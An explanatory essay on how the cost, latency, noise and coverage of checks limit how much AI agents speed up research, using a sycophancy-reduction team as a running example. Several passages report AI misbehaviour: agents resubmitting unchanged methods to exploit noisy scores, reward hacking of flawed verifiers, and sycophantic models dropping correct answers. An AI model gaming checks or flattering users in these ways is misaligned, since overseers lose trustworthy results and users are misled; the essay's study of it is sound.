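# Cost, latency, noise and coverage: how the quality of a check limits what AI can add to research

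## What a check is and why its four dimensions are kept apart

In research that uses artificial intelligence (AI), a check is any procedure that gives a verdict or a score on a piece of research output. Test suites check programs, and proof assistants (software that verifies each step of a formal proof) check mathematics. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, checks a language model. A colleague checks a draft by reading it for mistakes.

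AI systems speed up research most where a good check exists, and people in the field usually describe tasks as "verifiable" or not. But a task can count as verifiable even if its check is too expensive to use twice, takes a year to give an answer, gives a different answer each time, or tests only part of what matters. These faults limit AI's help in different ways, and fixing one often makes another worse. For example, a smaller test is cheaper but usually noisier.

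### The research loop

Most empirical research follows a loop: somebody proposes a change or a hypothesis, tries it out, checks the result, and uses the verdict to choose what to try next. An attempt is one candidate output that goes to a check. A round is one full trip through the loop, during which a team may make many attempts in parallel.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy handed nearly all of this to a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days on the training of a small language model and found 20 changes that shortened the training time. If it ran them one after another, each experiment took about four minutes, which is possible only with a very quick check. Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger (still fairly small) model, which trained 11% faster. This test was also a check,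 slower but closer to what a developer of large models would want to know.

AI systems now take part in every stage of research, from generating ideas and reading the literature to designing and running experiments, analysing the results, and writing and reviewing the paper (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous Research Agents*). Checking lags behind. Of the 24 runnable systems in the survey's sample, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. Nine of the systems close the loop without a human, and only one of those, which predates language-model agents, had its results validated by an outside test along the way. The survey's two coders agreed less often about autonomy than about released files, so the count of nine is less certain than the release figures. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who ran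 such agents at the AI company Anthropic, expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*).

### Cost, latency, noise and coverage

Real checks tend to be weak in several respects at once. The examples here are tidier than life, so that each has one weakness.

Cost is the money, computing and human labour that one check uses. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new training method improves its largest model. Training that model with the method would answer the question. It measures exactly what the laboratory cares about, a second run would give much the same result, and with enough chips the answer arrives in time to act on it. But hardly anyone could pay for twenty such runs. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post about software engineering ("SWE") from the AI safety organisation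 Redwood Research, says that much of the work of optimising full-scale training runs suits AI agents less well than ordinary programming does, because verifying that a change is correct and efficient requires expensive experiments.

The cost of a check also includes human labour. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models automation with two cost curves, one for a machine to produce the output and one for a human to verify it, and both costs have to be low. The cost of production depends on computing, which is abundant, while the cost of verification depends on human time and long experience, which are scarce.

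Latency is the time from submitting an attempt to getting its verdict, including any queue. A hospital might send 50,000 patients a new kind of reminder letter and look in its own records a year later to see how many have had a stroke. The lookup costs almost nothing, includes enough patients to give a steady answer, and measures what the hospital wanted to prevent, but the hospital has to wait a year for the result. A single piece of work can also have several checks with very different latencies. In conventional software development, according to a training course by Anthropic, automated tests show that code works after minutes, a human tester after days and real use after weeks.

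Planning research requires treating delay separately from cost, because extra money can fund a hundred follow-up studies at once without getting any of their results by next week. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* comes close to combining the two when it has the cost of verification "explode" for tasks with slow feedback, which is reasonable for deciding which jobs a firm will automate.

Noise is the variation in the verdict when someone repeats the check on the same attempt. For example, an evaluation might draw 16 questions at random from a large, well-made pool, ask a model to answer them and count the right answers. It takes a minute, costs pennies and, over many repetitions, covers the whole pool. Yet a model that can answer exactly half the pool will score 5 or lower, or 11 or higher, about one time in five. Averaging reduces this error slowly, since it takes four repetitions to halve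 the typical error.

The random draw matters because a team that always reuses the same 16 questions has a gap in coverage. However many times it repeats the evaluation, it won't learn how the model does on the rest of the pool.

Noise in a check can hinder AI agents, but they can also exploit it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

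Coverage is the share of what matters about an output that the check responds to. A unit test runs one small part of a program on fixed inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. It costs almost nothing, takes less than a second and gives the same result every time, but it will pass a program that no other programmer could read. The test covers all that matters if the program is a throwaway script, but misses something important if ten people have to maintain the program for years. Coverage therefore depends on the purpose of the work as well as on the test, and repeating the test doesn't raise it.

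Redwood Research's post gives an example of the gap. Its author set agents to build large programs against tests and metrics, and judged that they had done the equivalent of 3 to 12 months of useful work, but in low-quality code. This is one person's estimate, and the post does not name the projects. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied the same gap more formally. It graded agents' work on open-source software twice, once with the original programmers' test cases and once by hand against a rubric. METR suspected that the difference between the two kinds of grading partly explained why Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, could handle tasks of about an hour when graded by tests, while experienced developers in a METR trial had worked more slowly with AI than without.

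A check can miss definite requirements as well as matters of taste. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating checks for AI agents, describes an agent that has to refund a customer. Company policy also requires the agent to get confirmation beforehand and to report afterwards. Neither requirement appears in the task description, so a check based only on that description will miss both.

### Wei's verifier's law

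In 2025, Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gave the name "verifier's law" to the idea that AI advances fastest where checking is easy. Wei starts from the fact that solving a task and checking the solution can take very different amounts of effort. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A diet of bison and broccoli is easy to propose, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Wei's law is that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional" to how verifiable the task is. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

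He then breaks verifiability down into five properties, which overlap with the four dimensions without matching them one for one.

| Wei's property | What he means by it | Nearest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what good solutions are | None |
| Fast to verify | A few seconds per solution | Latency |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions at the same time | Cost, and the queue that forms part of latency |
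| Low noise | The verdict correlates with quality as tightly as possible | Noise and coverage together |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | None |

Objective truth has to be settled before a particular check can be assessed. If two researchers disagree about what a good explanation of a model's behaviour would look like, they cannot say how much of it a test covers. Continuous reward concerns how much a researcher learns from one result. Scores of 71 and 68 guide the next attempt better than two failures do. Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples can often produce such a score, and in those cases the remedy is to run more checks.

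Karpathy's *Verifiability* lists only three requirements for the environment in which an AI practises. It must be resettable (the AI can start a new attempt), efficient (the AI can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). "Efficient" combines cost and latency, and "rewardable" doesn't specify whether the reward is consistent (noise) or complete (coverage).

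Wei's "low noise" needs the most care, because it is really a condition on correlation, and a check can correlate badly with quality for two unrelated reasons. Let *q* be the quality that researchers care about. Let the score be *s = c + e*, where *c* is the part that stays the same every time someone repeats the check and *e* is random error, unrelated to *c* or *q*. Then

corr(*s*, *q*) = corr(*c*, *q*) × √( var(*c*) / (var(*c*) + var(*e*)) )

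The first factor falls when coverage is poor, and the square root falls when noise is high. Suppose two checks both have a correlation of 0.6 with quality, so they tie on Wei's property. One is a set of unit tests with no random error, whose score has a correlation of only 0.6 with quality because it ignores readability. The other is a small evaluation that covers everything, so its first factor is 1, but noise brings its square root down to 0.6. Averaging 16 runs of the small evaluation cuts the variance of its error to a sixteenth and raises its correlation with quality to about 0.95. The unit tests stay at 0.6 however many times they are run. A team that knows only the correlation therefore can't tell whether to run the check more times or write a different one.

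Wei's main evidence for the law is that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks, and that those benchmarks are easy to verify. But he also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore consists almost entirely of tasks with good checks, and there is little to compare them with. The word "proportional" can't be tested either, because nobody has a unit of verifiability. It seems best to treat the law as a sound rule of thumb about training, which leaves open how much faster a given research project will go.

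### Two ways a good check helps

Developers can use a check to train a model through reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes many attempts at a task, the check scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wei treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to create an RL environment, which is a task together with a way to score it. The model keeps what it learns and applies it to later tasks.

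An agent can also use a check while it works, with no change to the underlying model. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a cycle in which the agent does the work, runs the check, reads the result and keeps working until the check passes. Without a check, the agent stops when the work looks finished, and the user has to notice every mistake. Redwood Research's post explains why checks help so much on large programs. The agent first builds a test suite, then spends a huge amount of time improving its program against it. It still makes poor decisions, but the tests expose many of them, so few are fatal.

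Google's AlphaEvolve takes this second approach to an extreme. It proposes programs, ranks them with a test written for the specific problem, and builds on the best. One such problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side length one. Wei notes that it is fine for the method to overfit to that single problem, because the answer doesn't need to generalise.

Training a model and using it as an agent put different demands on a check. A two-hour test is tolerable for an agent that needs it twenty times in a project, but far too slow for a training process that needs it hundreds of thousands of times. Other checks are available only in training. Developers can use an answer key to train a model on old competition problems, but the agent that later meets an unsolved problem has no key. Redwood Research ranks tasks partly by whether the agent can run the check itself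 or only its developers can.

Either way, the verdict shapes the result. *Veritas* quotes the view that self-improvement in training and at the time of use are both "gated by the same bottleneck: the verifier", and adds that if the verifier has a flaw, the process optimises the flaw instead of the task. This is usually called reward hacking. Poor coverage is therefore more dangerous with a capable AI system than with a tired human, who would probably never find the gap.

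### The running example

The running example from here on is a team whose language model is sycophantic, meaning it gives up a correct answer when the user states a mistaken belief. The team wants to reduce this by changing the training recipe (the data, methods and settings that produce the model). An attempt is one changed recipe, ready to run. The full check is the test the team would choose if money and time were unlimited, which here means training the final model on the new recipe and observing how it behaves with users. A proxy check is a cheaper or faster substitute, such as training a small model and testing it on a sycophancy benchmark.

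All four dimensions appear here. The cost of each check comes from chips and sometimes human graders. Latency includes any time the attempt waits in a queue before training starts. There is noise because the same recipe gives a somewhat different score with a different random seed. Coverage can be incomplete because a benchmark of short factual questions may miss a model that flatters people in long conversations, or one that has learnt to contradict users who are right.

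In an illustrative setting, a researcher needs 8 hours to prepare an attempt, which costs $1,200 at $150 an hour, while an AI agent needs 1 hour, which costs $4. Both hourly rates come from Chen and colleagues, who paid human researchers $150 an hour and put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour. The $4 covers only the charge for running the agent's language model, not the chips that train the recipes or the people who supervise. One hour per attempt is a plausible assumption. In the same study, five agents worked for up to 48 hours on each problem and produced roughly 150 scored methods, which is at most about 1.6 agent-hours per method, including half an hour of training.

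On these numbers, an attempt costs $4 to prepare with the agent and $1,200 with the researcher, a 300-fold difference. But both recipes are still untested, and testing costs the same whoever wrote them.

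## How the cost of a check limits the number of attempts

In the running example, an AI agent prepares a changed recipe at one three-hundredth of a researcher's cost. How many more recipes the team can try on the same budget depends on the cost of each test.

### Pricing a check

The price of a check can include computing, fees for calling language models, pay for human graders, and a share of what it cost to build the check. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark of eight small research problems in machine learning. It uses rates of $2.50 for an hour on an H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, and $119 for an hour of an expert's time. Each problem took about 30 hours to design and build, or roughly $3,570 at the expert's rate. Spread over 100 attempts at one problem, that would add about $36 to the price of each check, and over 10,000 attempts it would add about 36 cents.

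Suppose the sycophancy team's proxy check trains a small model for half an hour on one H100, which costs $1.25, and spends 75 cents on model calls to ask the benchmark's questions and grade the answers. If somebody else has already built the benchmark, the check costs $2. Human graders would make it much more expensive, because five minutes of reading at $150 an hour costs $12.50. The full check has to train the final model, which costs $50,000 if it takes 20,000 chip-hours.

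Many real checks fall in between. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) needed 200 H200 chips for 24 hours to evaluate a research agent on 20 tasks, ten times each. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that comes to $12,000, and probably more in practice, since the H200 is newer than the H100.

Even running a finished model through a benchmark can be expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running many models on three benchmarks (science questions, competition mathematics and software repair) at prices charged between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a fixed score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year, but the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Across all models, the cost of running a benchmark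 stayed flat or rose, and for some models a single pass through the software benchmark cost thousands of dollars. The group that supplied the usage data often ran a benchmark 8 to 16 times per model, so it paid more than the single-pass cost.

The figure for record-holders is approximate because it rests on only five to seven models per benchmark, but the direction of the trend still matters for planning. The check will get cheaper every year for a team that can study its question on a model of fixed ability, but it may get more expensive for a team whose question is about the newest model. Gundlach and colleagues warn that more expensive evaluation slows iteration.

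### How many attempts a budget buys

Let *g* be the cost of preparing an attempt and *c* the cost of checking it once. A budget *B* then buys

*n* = *B* / (*g* + *c*)

attempts. (A team may also want to spend some of its budget on repeating checks, which complicates the sum.) If the team has to build the check itself, it can subtract the building cost from *B* before dividing. This is more exact than adding a share to *c*, because the share shrinks as the attempts multiply.

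AI assistance lowers *g*. If preparation became free, the budget would buy *B*/*c* attempts, so the gain can never exceed

(*g* + *c*) / *c* = 1 + *g*/*c*

where *g* is the cost of preparation before AI. With *g* at $1,200 for the researcher and $4 for the agent, the running example comes out like this:

| Cost of one check | Cost per attempt, researcher | Cost per attempt, agent | Gain in attempts per dollar | Ceiling if preparation were free |
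|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1,202 | $6 | 200 times | 601 times |
| $100 | $1,300 | $104 | 12.5 times | 13 times |
| $1,200 | $2,400 | $1,204 | 2 times | 2 times |
| $50,000 | $51,200 | $50,004 | 1.02 times | 1.02 times |

With the $2 check, a budget of $1 million pays for 831 attempts by the researcher or 166,666 by the agent. With the $50,000 training run, the same budget pays for 19 attempts by either, though it is only $80 short of covering a twentieth by the agent.

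The table also shows that a cheaper agent would help more when checks are cheap. At $2 a check, the agent's fee is two thirds of the cost of an attempt, so halving the fee would buy 50% more attempts for the same money. At $100 a check, the agent already provides nearly all of the possible gain, so a lower fee would add few attempts.

The main expense in a project can be the agent or the checks. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an agent rewrote programs that play simulated social dilemmas. Each round of its work used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that model providers charge for), while each evaluation used 5,000 to 10,000, so the agent was the main expense. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week project in which checks dominated. The project used about 2,400 chip-hours. Most runs were short, with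 a median of about 2.5 hours, but a smaller number of large validation runs on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, took most of the computing.

In TasteVal, expert researchers cost an average of $9,123 per run, and the best AI model cost $282. Both had up to 40 hours on one H100, worth $100. If a run that uses its full allowance counts as one attempt, free preparation would allow at most 91 times as many runs per dollar as with the experts. The model allowed 32 times as many.

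The formula assumes that money can be moved freely between expenses, which is often untrue. A university group, for example, may have a salary budget and a fixed allocation of chips. To find how many attempts it can make, the group divides the amount of each resource by what one attempt uses and takes the smallest result. If chips run out first, spending less on salaries to prepare each attempt does not increase the number of attempts.

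### Diminishing returns to attempts

Making two hundred times as many attempts brings less than two hundred times as much progress. Suppose recipe quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), each recipe is an independent draw, and the check always identifies the best recipe tried. The expected best of 4 recipes is then 1.03 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.77 for 16 recipes and about 2.5 for 100.

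The gains shrink because better recipes quickly become rare. About one recipe in 6 is more than one standard deviation above the average, one in 44 is more than two above, and one in 741 is more than three above. Each further standard deviation takes a larger multiple of attempts than the last. In the running example, a little over $12,000 pays for ten attempts by the researcher or about 2,000 by the agent, when each check costs $2. With 200 times the attempts, the agent's expected best is 3.4 standard deviations above the average, a bit more than double the researcher's 1.5.

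The independence assumption fails in practice. An agent learns from earlier results, so its later attempts may be better than fresh draws, but it can also get stuck. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming problem, and the runs levelled off at scores from 68 to 100. The low-scoring runs stayed low even with much more computing. A map of the submitted solutions by similarity showed that each run had mostly kept refining the kind of solution it found early on.

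The researchers then compared three ways to spend the same budget, between about $60 and $1,000 a run, on 13 tasks with cheap and exactly repeatable scoring. On a scale from 0 for the worst result on a task to 1 for the best, one long run averaged 0.47 and the best of four shorter runs averaged 0.54. The third method averaged 0.78. It periodically copied the agent's files to four new agents with no memory of the conversation, let each work for a while, and continued with the best. For these agents, extra attempts helped far more when something made them different from the earlier ones.

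Other budget comparisons also show that extra spending can add little. In *AGL-SKILL* (2026), coding agents were used to improve other agents. On two benchmarks, the coding agents found the same solutions about as often with $5 as with $25. *RSIGym* (2026) gave six research agents equal allowances to improve a small language model. Among the four best, spending more was not associated with a higher score, and doubling the allowance for two agents produced mixed results.

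### Choosing what to test

When checks are expensive, the team cannot raise *n* much, but it can still change which recipes it tests. With 19 full training runs, the expected best recipe is about 1.8 standard deviations above the average. If better judgement raised the average quality of the tested recipes by half a standard deviation, the expected best would rise by the same amount. To get that improvement by adding runs alone, the team would need about 64 runs instead of 19, which would cost an extra $2.25 million.

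Foster and colleagues tested this kind of selection. Their research agent had 24 hours on one chip for each task, and it could write candidate programs much faster than it could train and score them. In the guided version, the agent wrote 15 candidates at each step and ran only the one that won a knockout tournament judged by a language model. The guided agent reached the unguided agent's 24-hour score in about 15 hours, and its final score was 0.711, compared with 0.684 for the unguided agent. When the language model could also run five-minute pilot experiments, the final score was 0.729.

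Running every candidate and keeping the one with the best validation score, without counting the resources spent on the others, would have given 0.748. The pilots therefore achieved about 70% of the gain possible from perfect selection at this step. In a separate test on pairs of past solutions, individual models picked the better one 65 to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 79% with five minutes of pilot experiments and 84% with four hours. The judge is therefore far from reliable without experimental evidence, but a few minutes of experiments provide most of the benefit.

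*PrimeScientist* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws on one budget for both planning and testing. It keeps a tree of research plans, spreading its effort across branches while most of the budget remains and concentrating on the best ones as it runs down. On 12 AI research tasks, it scored 0.77 with 13 attempts on average, while a simpler agent that kept refining one line of work scored 0.70 with 27 attempts and the same token allowance. However, each method ran only one search per task, and one task accounts for much of the gap; without it, the scores are 0.75 and 0.73. When the researchers repeated a comparison three times on six programming tasks with a weaker model, the scores were equal and the number of attempts fell by about a quarter. The reduction in attempts therefore looks better supported than the gain in quality. It would matter most where each attempt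 needs a costly training run, but the study did not match the two methods on chip-hours.

A team also saves money when it can predict a result well enough to skip the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results so far. The simplest forecast is that the next score will equal the last one. The best models' error was about halfway between the error of that forecast and the minimum that random variation allows.

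### Efficiency with experiments and research judgement

According to Redwood Research's post on software tasks, written around March 2026, an AI system that could use expensive resources more efficiently than the best human experts would effectively have research taste that matches or exceeds theirs. "Taste" here means the ability to make good calls in cases that aren't straightforward. The post described this capability as "at least several years away".

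TasteVal, published in October 2026, measures something very similar. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments. Everyone uses the same coding agent. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two of them attempt each problem under the same conditions, and kept the best human attempt. They compared how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. A model that needs 10 chip-hours where the expert needed 20 has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

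AI was forecast to take several years to pass experts in research judgement. It did so within months if research judgement is just efficiency with experiments, but there are good reasons to doubt that it is. TasteVal's experiments are cheap, with a whole run using at most $100 of chip time, and scoring usually takes under ten minutes and has little noise. The problems are also chosen in advance, so nobody has to decide what is worth working on. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half. We would expect such a drop if part of the models' advantage came from having a clear check, but it was not statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts used for comparison had seen the rule.

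In the transcripts, the people with the strongest runs began by measuring how much a score varied from one run to the next, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another leading Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything, yet the best of them needed less computing than the experts to reach the same score. So a model can be efficient without expert judgement, at least on problems where a wrong conclusion does little harm and the next experiment will soon correct it. A team with 19 training runs at $50,000 each loses much more if it misreads one lucky result.

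AI judgement looks worse in less tidy projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents ran hundreds of chip-hours of real experiments without trouble but committed too quickly to unpromising approaches, even though their instructions required a minimum period of exploration. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) describes an agent that improved a search system for telecom support tickets in 17 experiments and less than a week on one chip. The agent's system did not match the best human-built one, which had taken ten months and used components that the agent never tried. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well agents predict and choose experiments, reports that METR assessed four leading AI laboratories and saw no sign that they depended on agents to choose research directions or allocate budgets.

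Equating efficiency with judgement therefore seems too simple. The two are the same if "judgement" means only progress per experiment, and in that sense AI systems have overtaken experts on small problems with good checks. The same has not been shown for expensive experiments or for choosing problems, which is where a laboratory that can do only a few large training runs most needs judgement.

### Progress from fast, unoriginal work

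Redwood Research's post also argues that AI could speed up research before it has good taste. As its author understands it, much of the current progress in AI comes from fairly uninteresting work that needs few new ideas. Engineers with mediocre taste who worked very fast would still speed up progress a lot, provided humans supplied the ideas and some of the judgement.

TasteVal supports this. A language model classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found that every component already existed in the literature. Most of the submissions that did well against the experts combined published techniques. The experts hadn't invented anything either: 72% of their submissions also combined published techniques, and 20% were standard recipes with adjusted settings. On problems like these, a system can beat good researchers by applying known techniques well.

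The reply is weaker when each check costs more. The post's author describes making up for agents' poor judgement by having them do a project much more thoroughly, which meant more low-value work. That is reasonable at $2 a check but would be far too expensive at $50,000, where preparing attempts faster gains only the 2% shown in the table.

AI agents can also make the check itself cheaper. The post lists writing optimised versions of experiments among the jobs that agents can already do well, as long as a precise specification exists and small runs can confirm that the fast version behaves like the slow one. If an agent cut the cost of the sycophancy team's training run by 10%, to $45,000, the team could afford 11% more attempts. This saving would require no new idea about sycophancy, and it would add over four times as many attempts as making all preparation free.

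## How a slow check limits the number of rounds

The cost of a check doesn't determine how long it takes. The sycophancy team's full training run uses 20,000 chip-hours and costs $50,000. If the work divides evenly, the run takes 100 hours on 200 chips or 10 hours on 2,000 chips for the same money, though in practice some time goes on communication between chips. Now suppose the team surveys a panel of users every three months about whether the model tells them what they want to hear. Each survey might cost a few hundred dollars, but if a recipe just misses one, the team has to wait almost three months to test it.

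Cost limits how many attempts a team can check, while latency limits how often it can use the results of one batch to plan the next.

### Counting rounds

Let *g* now stand for the time needed to prepare an attempt, and let *v* be the wait for its verdict. In a period of length *T*, a team that waits for each verdict before starting again completes

*T* / (*g* + *v*)

rounds. AI assistance shortens *g*. The ceiling on the gain is the same as for cost, with hours in place of dollars: 1 + *g*/*v*, where *g* is the preparation time before AI.

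In the running example, the researcher needs 8 hours to prepare a recipe and the agent needs 1. Over twelve weeks, or 2,016 hours, they complete these numbers of rounds:

| Wait for the verdict | Rounds, researcher | Rounds, agent | Gain in rate | Ceiling if preparation took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 237 | 1,344 | 5.7 times | 17 times |
| 8 hours | 126 | 224 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
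| 1 day | 63 | 80 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 weeks | 5 | 5 | 1.02 times | 1.02 times |

The table's figures are for a researcher who works day and night. With the half-hour check, a researcher who works normal hours would complete about one round per working day, or 5 a week, while the agent could complete 112, or 22 times as many. With the two-week check, normal hours make little difference. Even if the researcher's 8 hours of preparation take up a full calendar day, the agent completes only about 7% more rounds.

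The wait also includes the time before anyone reads the result. A half-hour test that finishes at 6 p.m. on Friday has a latency of more than 63 hours if nobody looks at it until 9 a.m. on Monday. An agent can remove that delay by reading the result immediately, but it cannot make the training run finish sooner.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the general argument in 1967, about computers with many processors. Suppose a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same. The whole job then becomes

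1 / ( (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* )

times faster. However large *s* is, the gain stays below 1/(1 − *p*), so the part that did not speed up sets the ceiling. With the half-hour check, preparation takes 8 of the researcher's 8.5 hours, so *p* is 94%. The agent makes that part 8 times faster, which gives the 5.7 in the table. With the two-week check, *p* is only 2.3%.

A faster check becomes more valuable once AI has sped up the preparation. Cutting the half-hour check to 15 minutes would give the researcher 3% more rounds and the agent 20% more. A quicker test that a team rejected before it had agents may now be worth the trouble.

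*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the efficiency of AI training. Suppose training involves two necessary processes that each use half the computing. If AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient and doesn't change the other, training becomes just under twice as efficient. Progress comes in a "growth spurt" and then stalls, unless AI also improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more where verification takes few resources, as in running finished models more efficiently, than where it takes many, as in designing model architectures.

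### What parallel attempts can replace

A team with a slow check can submit many attempts at once. This gives it more attempts to choose from, but it can't use the results of one attempt to improve another in the same round.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the team starts every round from the best recipe so far. Each new recipe is better or worse than that one by a random amount, which follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the check is exact. The team can divide 100 attempts in several ways:

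| Schedule | Expected improvement, in standard deviations | Time with a two-week check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round of 100 attempts | 2.5 | 2 weeks |
| 10 rounds of 10 attempts | 15.4 | 20 weeks |
| 100 rounds of 1 attempt | 39.9 | 200 weeks |

The model overstates the gains from the longer schedules, because improvements actually get harder to find as a recipe gets better. At the other extreme, if the team already has a list of 100 recipes and only wants to know which is best, earlier results don't affect later attempts, and all three schedules give 2.5. A team therefore loses more by working in parallel when its next idea depends more on the last result.

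Extra attempts still help when the number of rounds is fixed. With the two-week check, five rounds fit into twelve weeks, and the expected improvement over those rounds is 7.7 standard deviations with 10 attempts per round and 16.2 with 1,000. On these assumptions, making a hundred times as many attempts per round helps slightly more than doubling the number of rounds. The most successful method in the experiments by Cai and colleagues combined the two approaches by running four agents in parallel and starting the next stage from the best of them.

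Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, have an explicit rule that their coding agents may send an experiment to another machine only if it is fully independent of the others. In one of their projects, an agent spent over 20 hours trying to improve an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Across more than 40 experiments, it found that one change reduced the model's prediction error (measured by perplexity) by about 3% and another by about 2%. It then tested the optimiser with neither change, with each alone and with both, and found that the gains nearly added up. The agent could run these four tests at once only because earlier rounds had identified the two changes to combine.

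Running attempts in parallel also requires enough chips. If the sycophancy team has eight chips and wants to test 100 recipes for half an hour each, the last results arrive after 6.5 hours instead of half an hour.

### Experiments as a limit on automated AI research

Forecasts of automated AI research usually consider experiments in terms of the computing power they need. Cunningham and colleagues list computing power for experiments, human labour and data among the inputs that could hold back progress as models improve. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. An AI that replaced every researcher at such a company would still have to run experiments.

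How tight this limit is depends on whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote with others, calls their findings inconclusive. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the same group write that the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

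Their paper also roughly estimates how close such an acceleration is. AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or chips if each one-point rise on an index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the recent figure at around 9%, based on reported speed-ups among engineers, and think it has been rising. By Amdahl's argument, the figure would fall if waiting for experiments took up most of each round.

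The model measures experiments by the computing they use and has no separate term for how long each one takes. This is reasonable when extra chips can shorten the experiment, as in the team's full training run. It works less well for a check that has to follow users for three months, because extra chips can't shorten it. An estimate based on computing alone could therefore be too optimistic about research that depends on such checks, even if it is right about research on training efficiency.

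### Choosing while results are outstanding

A team can carry on making decisions while it waits. In the theory of learning with delayed feedback, a learner repeatedly chooses an option and finds out only some steps later how well the choice did. The usual measure of failure is regret, the total reward the learner would have received from always choosing the option that turned out best, minus the total it did receive.

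According to *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013), the damage from delay depends on whether each option's average reward stays fixed over time. If it does, and rewards vary at random around that average, delay adds a term to the regret that depends on the largest number of results outstanding at once. For example, a website that shows 1,000 advertisements a day and learns about clicks two days late has about 2,000 results outstanding. Because of the delay, it makes roughly that many poorly informed choices, whether it runs for a month or for ten years.

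Delay does more harm if the rewards can change in any way, even if an opponent chooses them, because it then multiplies the guaranteed limit on regret instead of adding to it. For this case, Joulani and colleagues have several copies of a learner take turns. With a delay of 99 steps, there are 100 copies, and each makes every hundredth decision, so it always has its last result before it chooses again. But each copy learns from only a hundredth of the data. If the limit on one learner's regret over *n* decisions grows as √*n*, the limit for all the copies together is 100 × √(*n*/100), or ten times √*n*.

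Later work reduced this contrast for problems where the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the best limits now have an added term both when rewards can change arbitrarily and when their averages are fixed, but the term grows with the length of the problem only in the first case.

The result for stable options is encouraging for a team that has ten finished recipes and wants to find the best by serving them to users over a long period. It is much less relevant to inventing recipes, because the theory assumes that the list of options is complete from the start. It doesn't cover a team that works out why ten recipes failed and uses that to write an eleventh. A one-off penalty can also be large in a short project. A two-week delay uses up a sixth of a twelve-week project before the first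 result arrives.

### Human review as a queue

When the check is a human reviewer, the wait depends on how much work other people submit. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, and both the gaps between arrivals and the review times vary at random. If the reviewer can handle *μ* items a week and *λ* arrive, the average time from submission to verdict is

1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

weeks, provided that *λ* is smaller than *μ*. A reviewer who can handle 10 items a week returns work after 0.2 weeks, or one working day, when 5 arrive each week. When 9 arrive, the average is a full week. An 80% increase in submissions has made everyone wait five times as long, although the reviewer still has spare time. To get the average back to one day, the reviewer would need to be able to handle 14 items a week.

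The delay grows so quickly because arrivals and review times are irregular. A reviewer who is idle on Tuesday cannot use that time when four items arrive together on Thursday. If 9 items a week arrived at even intervals and each took exactly four hours to review, none would have to wait. At 10 or more random arrivals a week, the average delay in the model never stabilizes, and the backlog tends to grow as long as people keep submitting.

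Making agents wait for a verdict before they submit again would limit the backlog, but it would not give them more rounds. If ten agents share one reviewer who gives 10 verdicts a week, each agent completes about one round a week, even if it can prepare an attempt in an hour.

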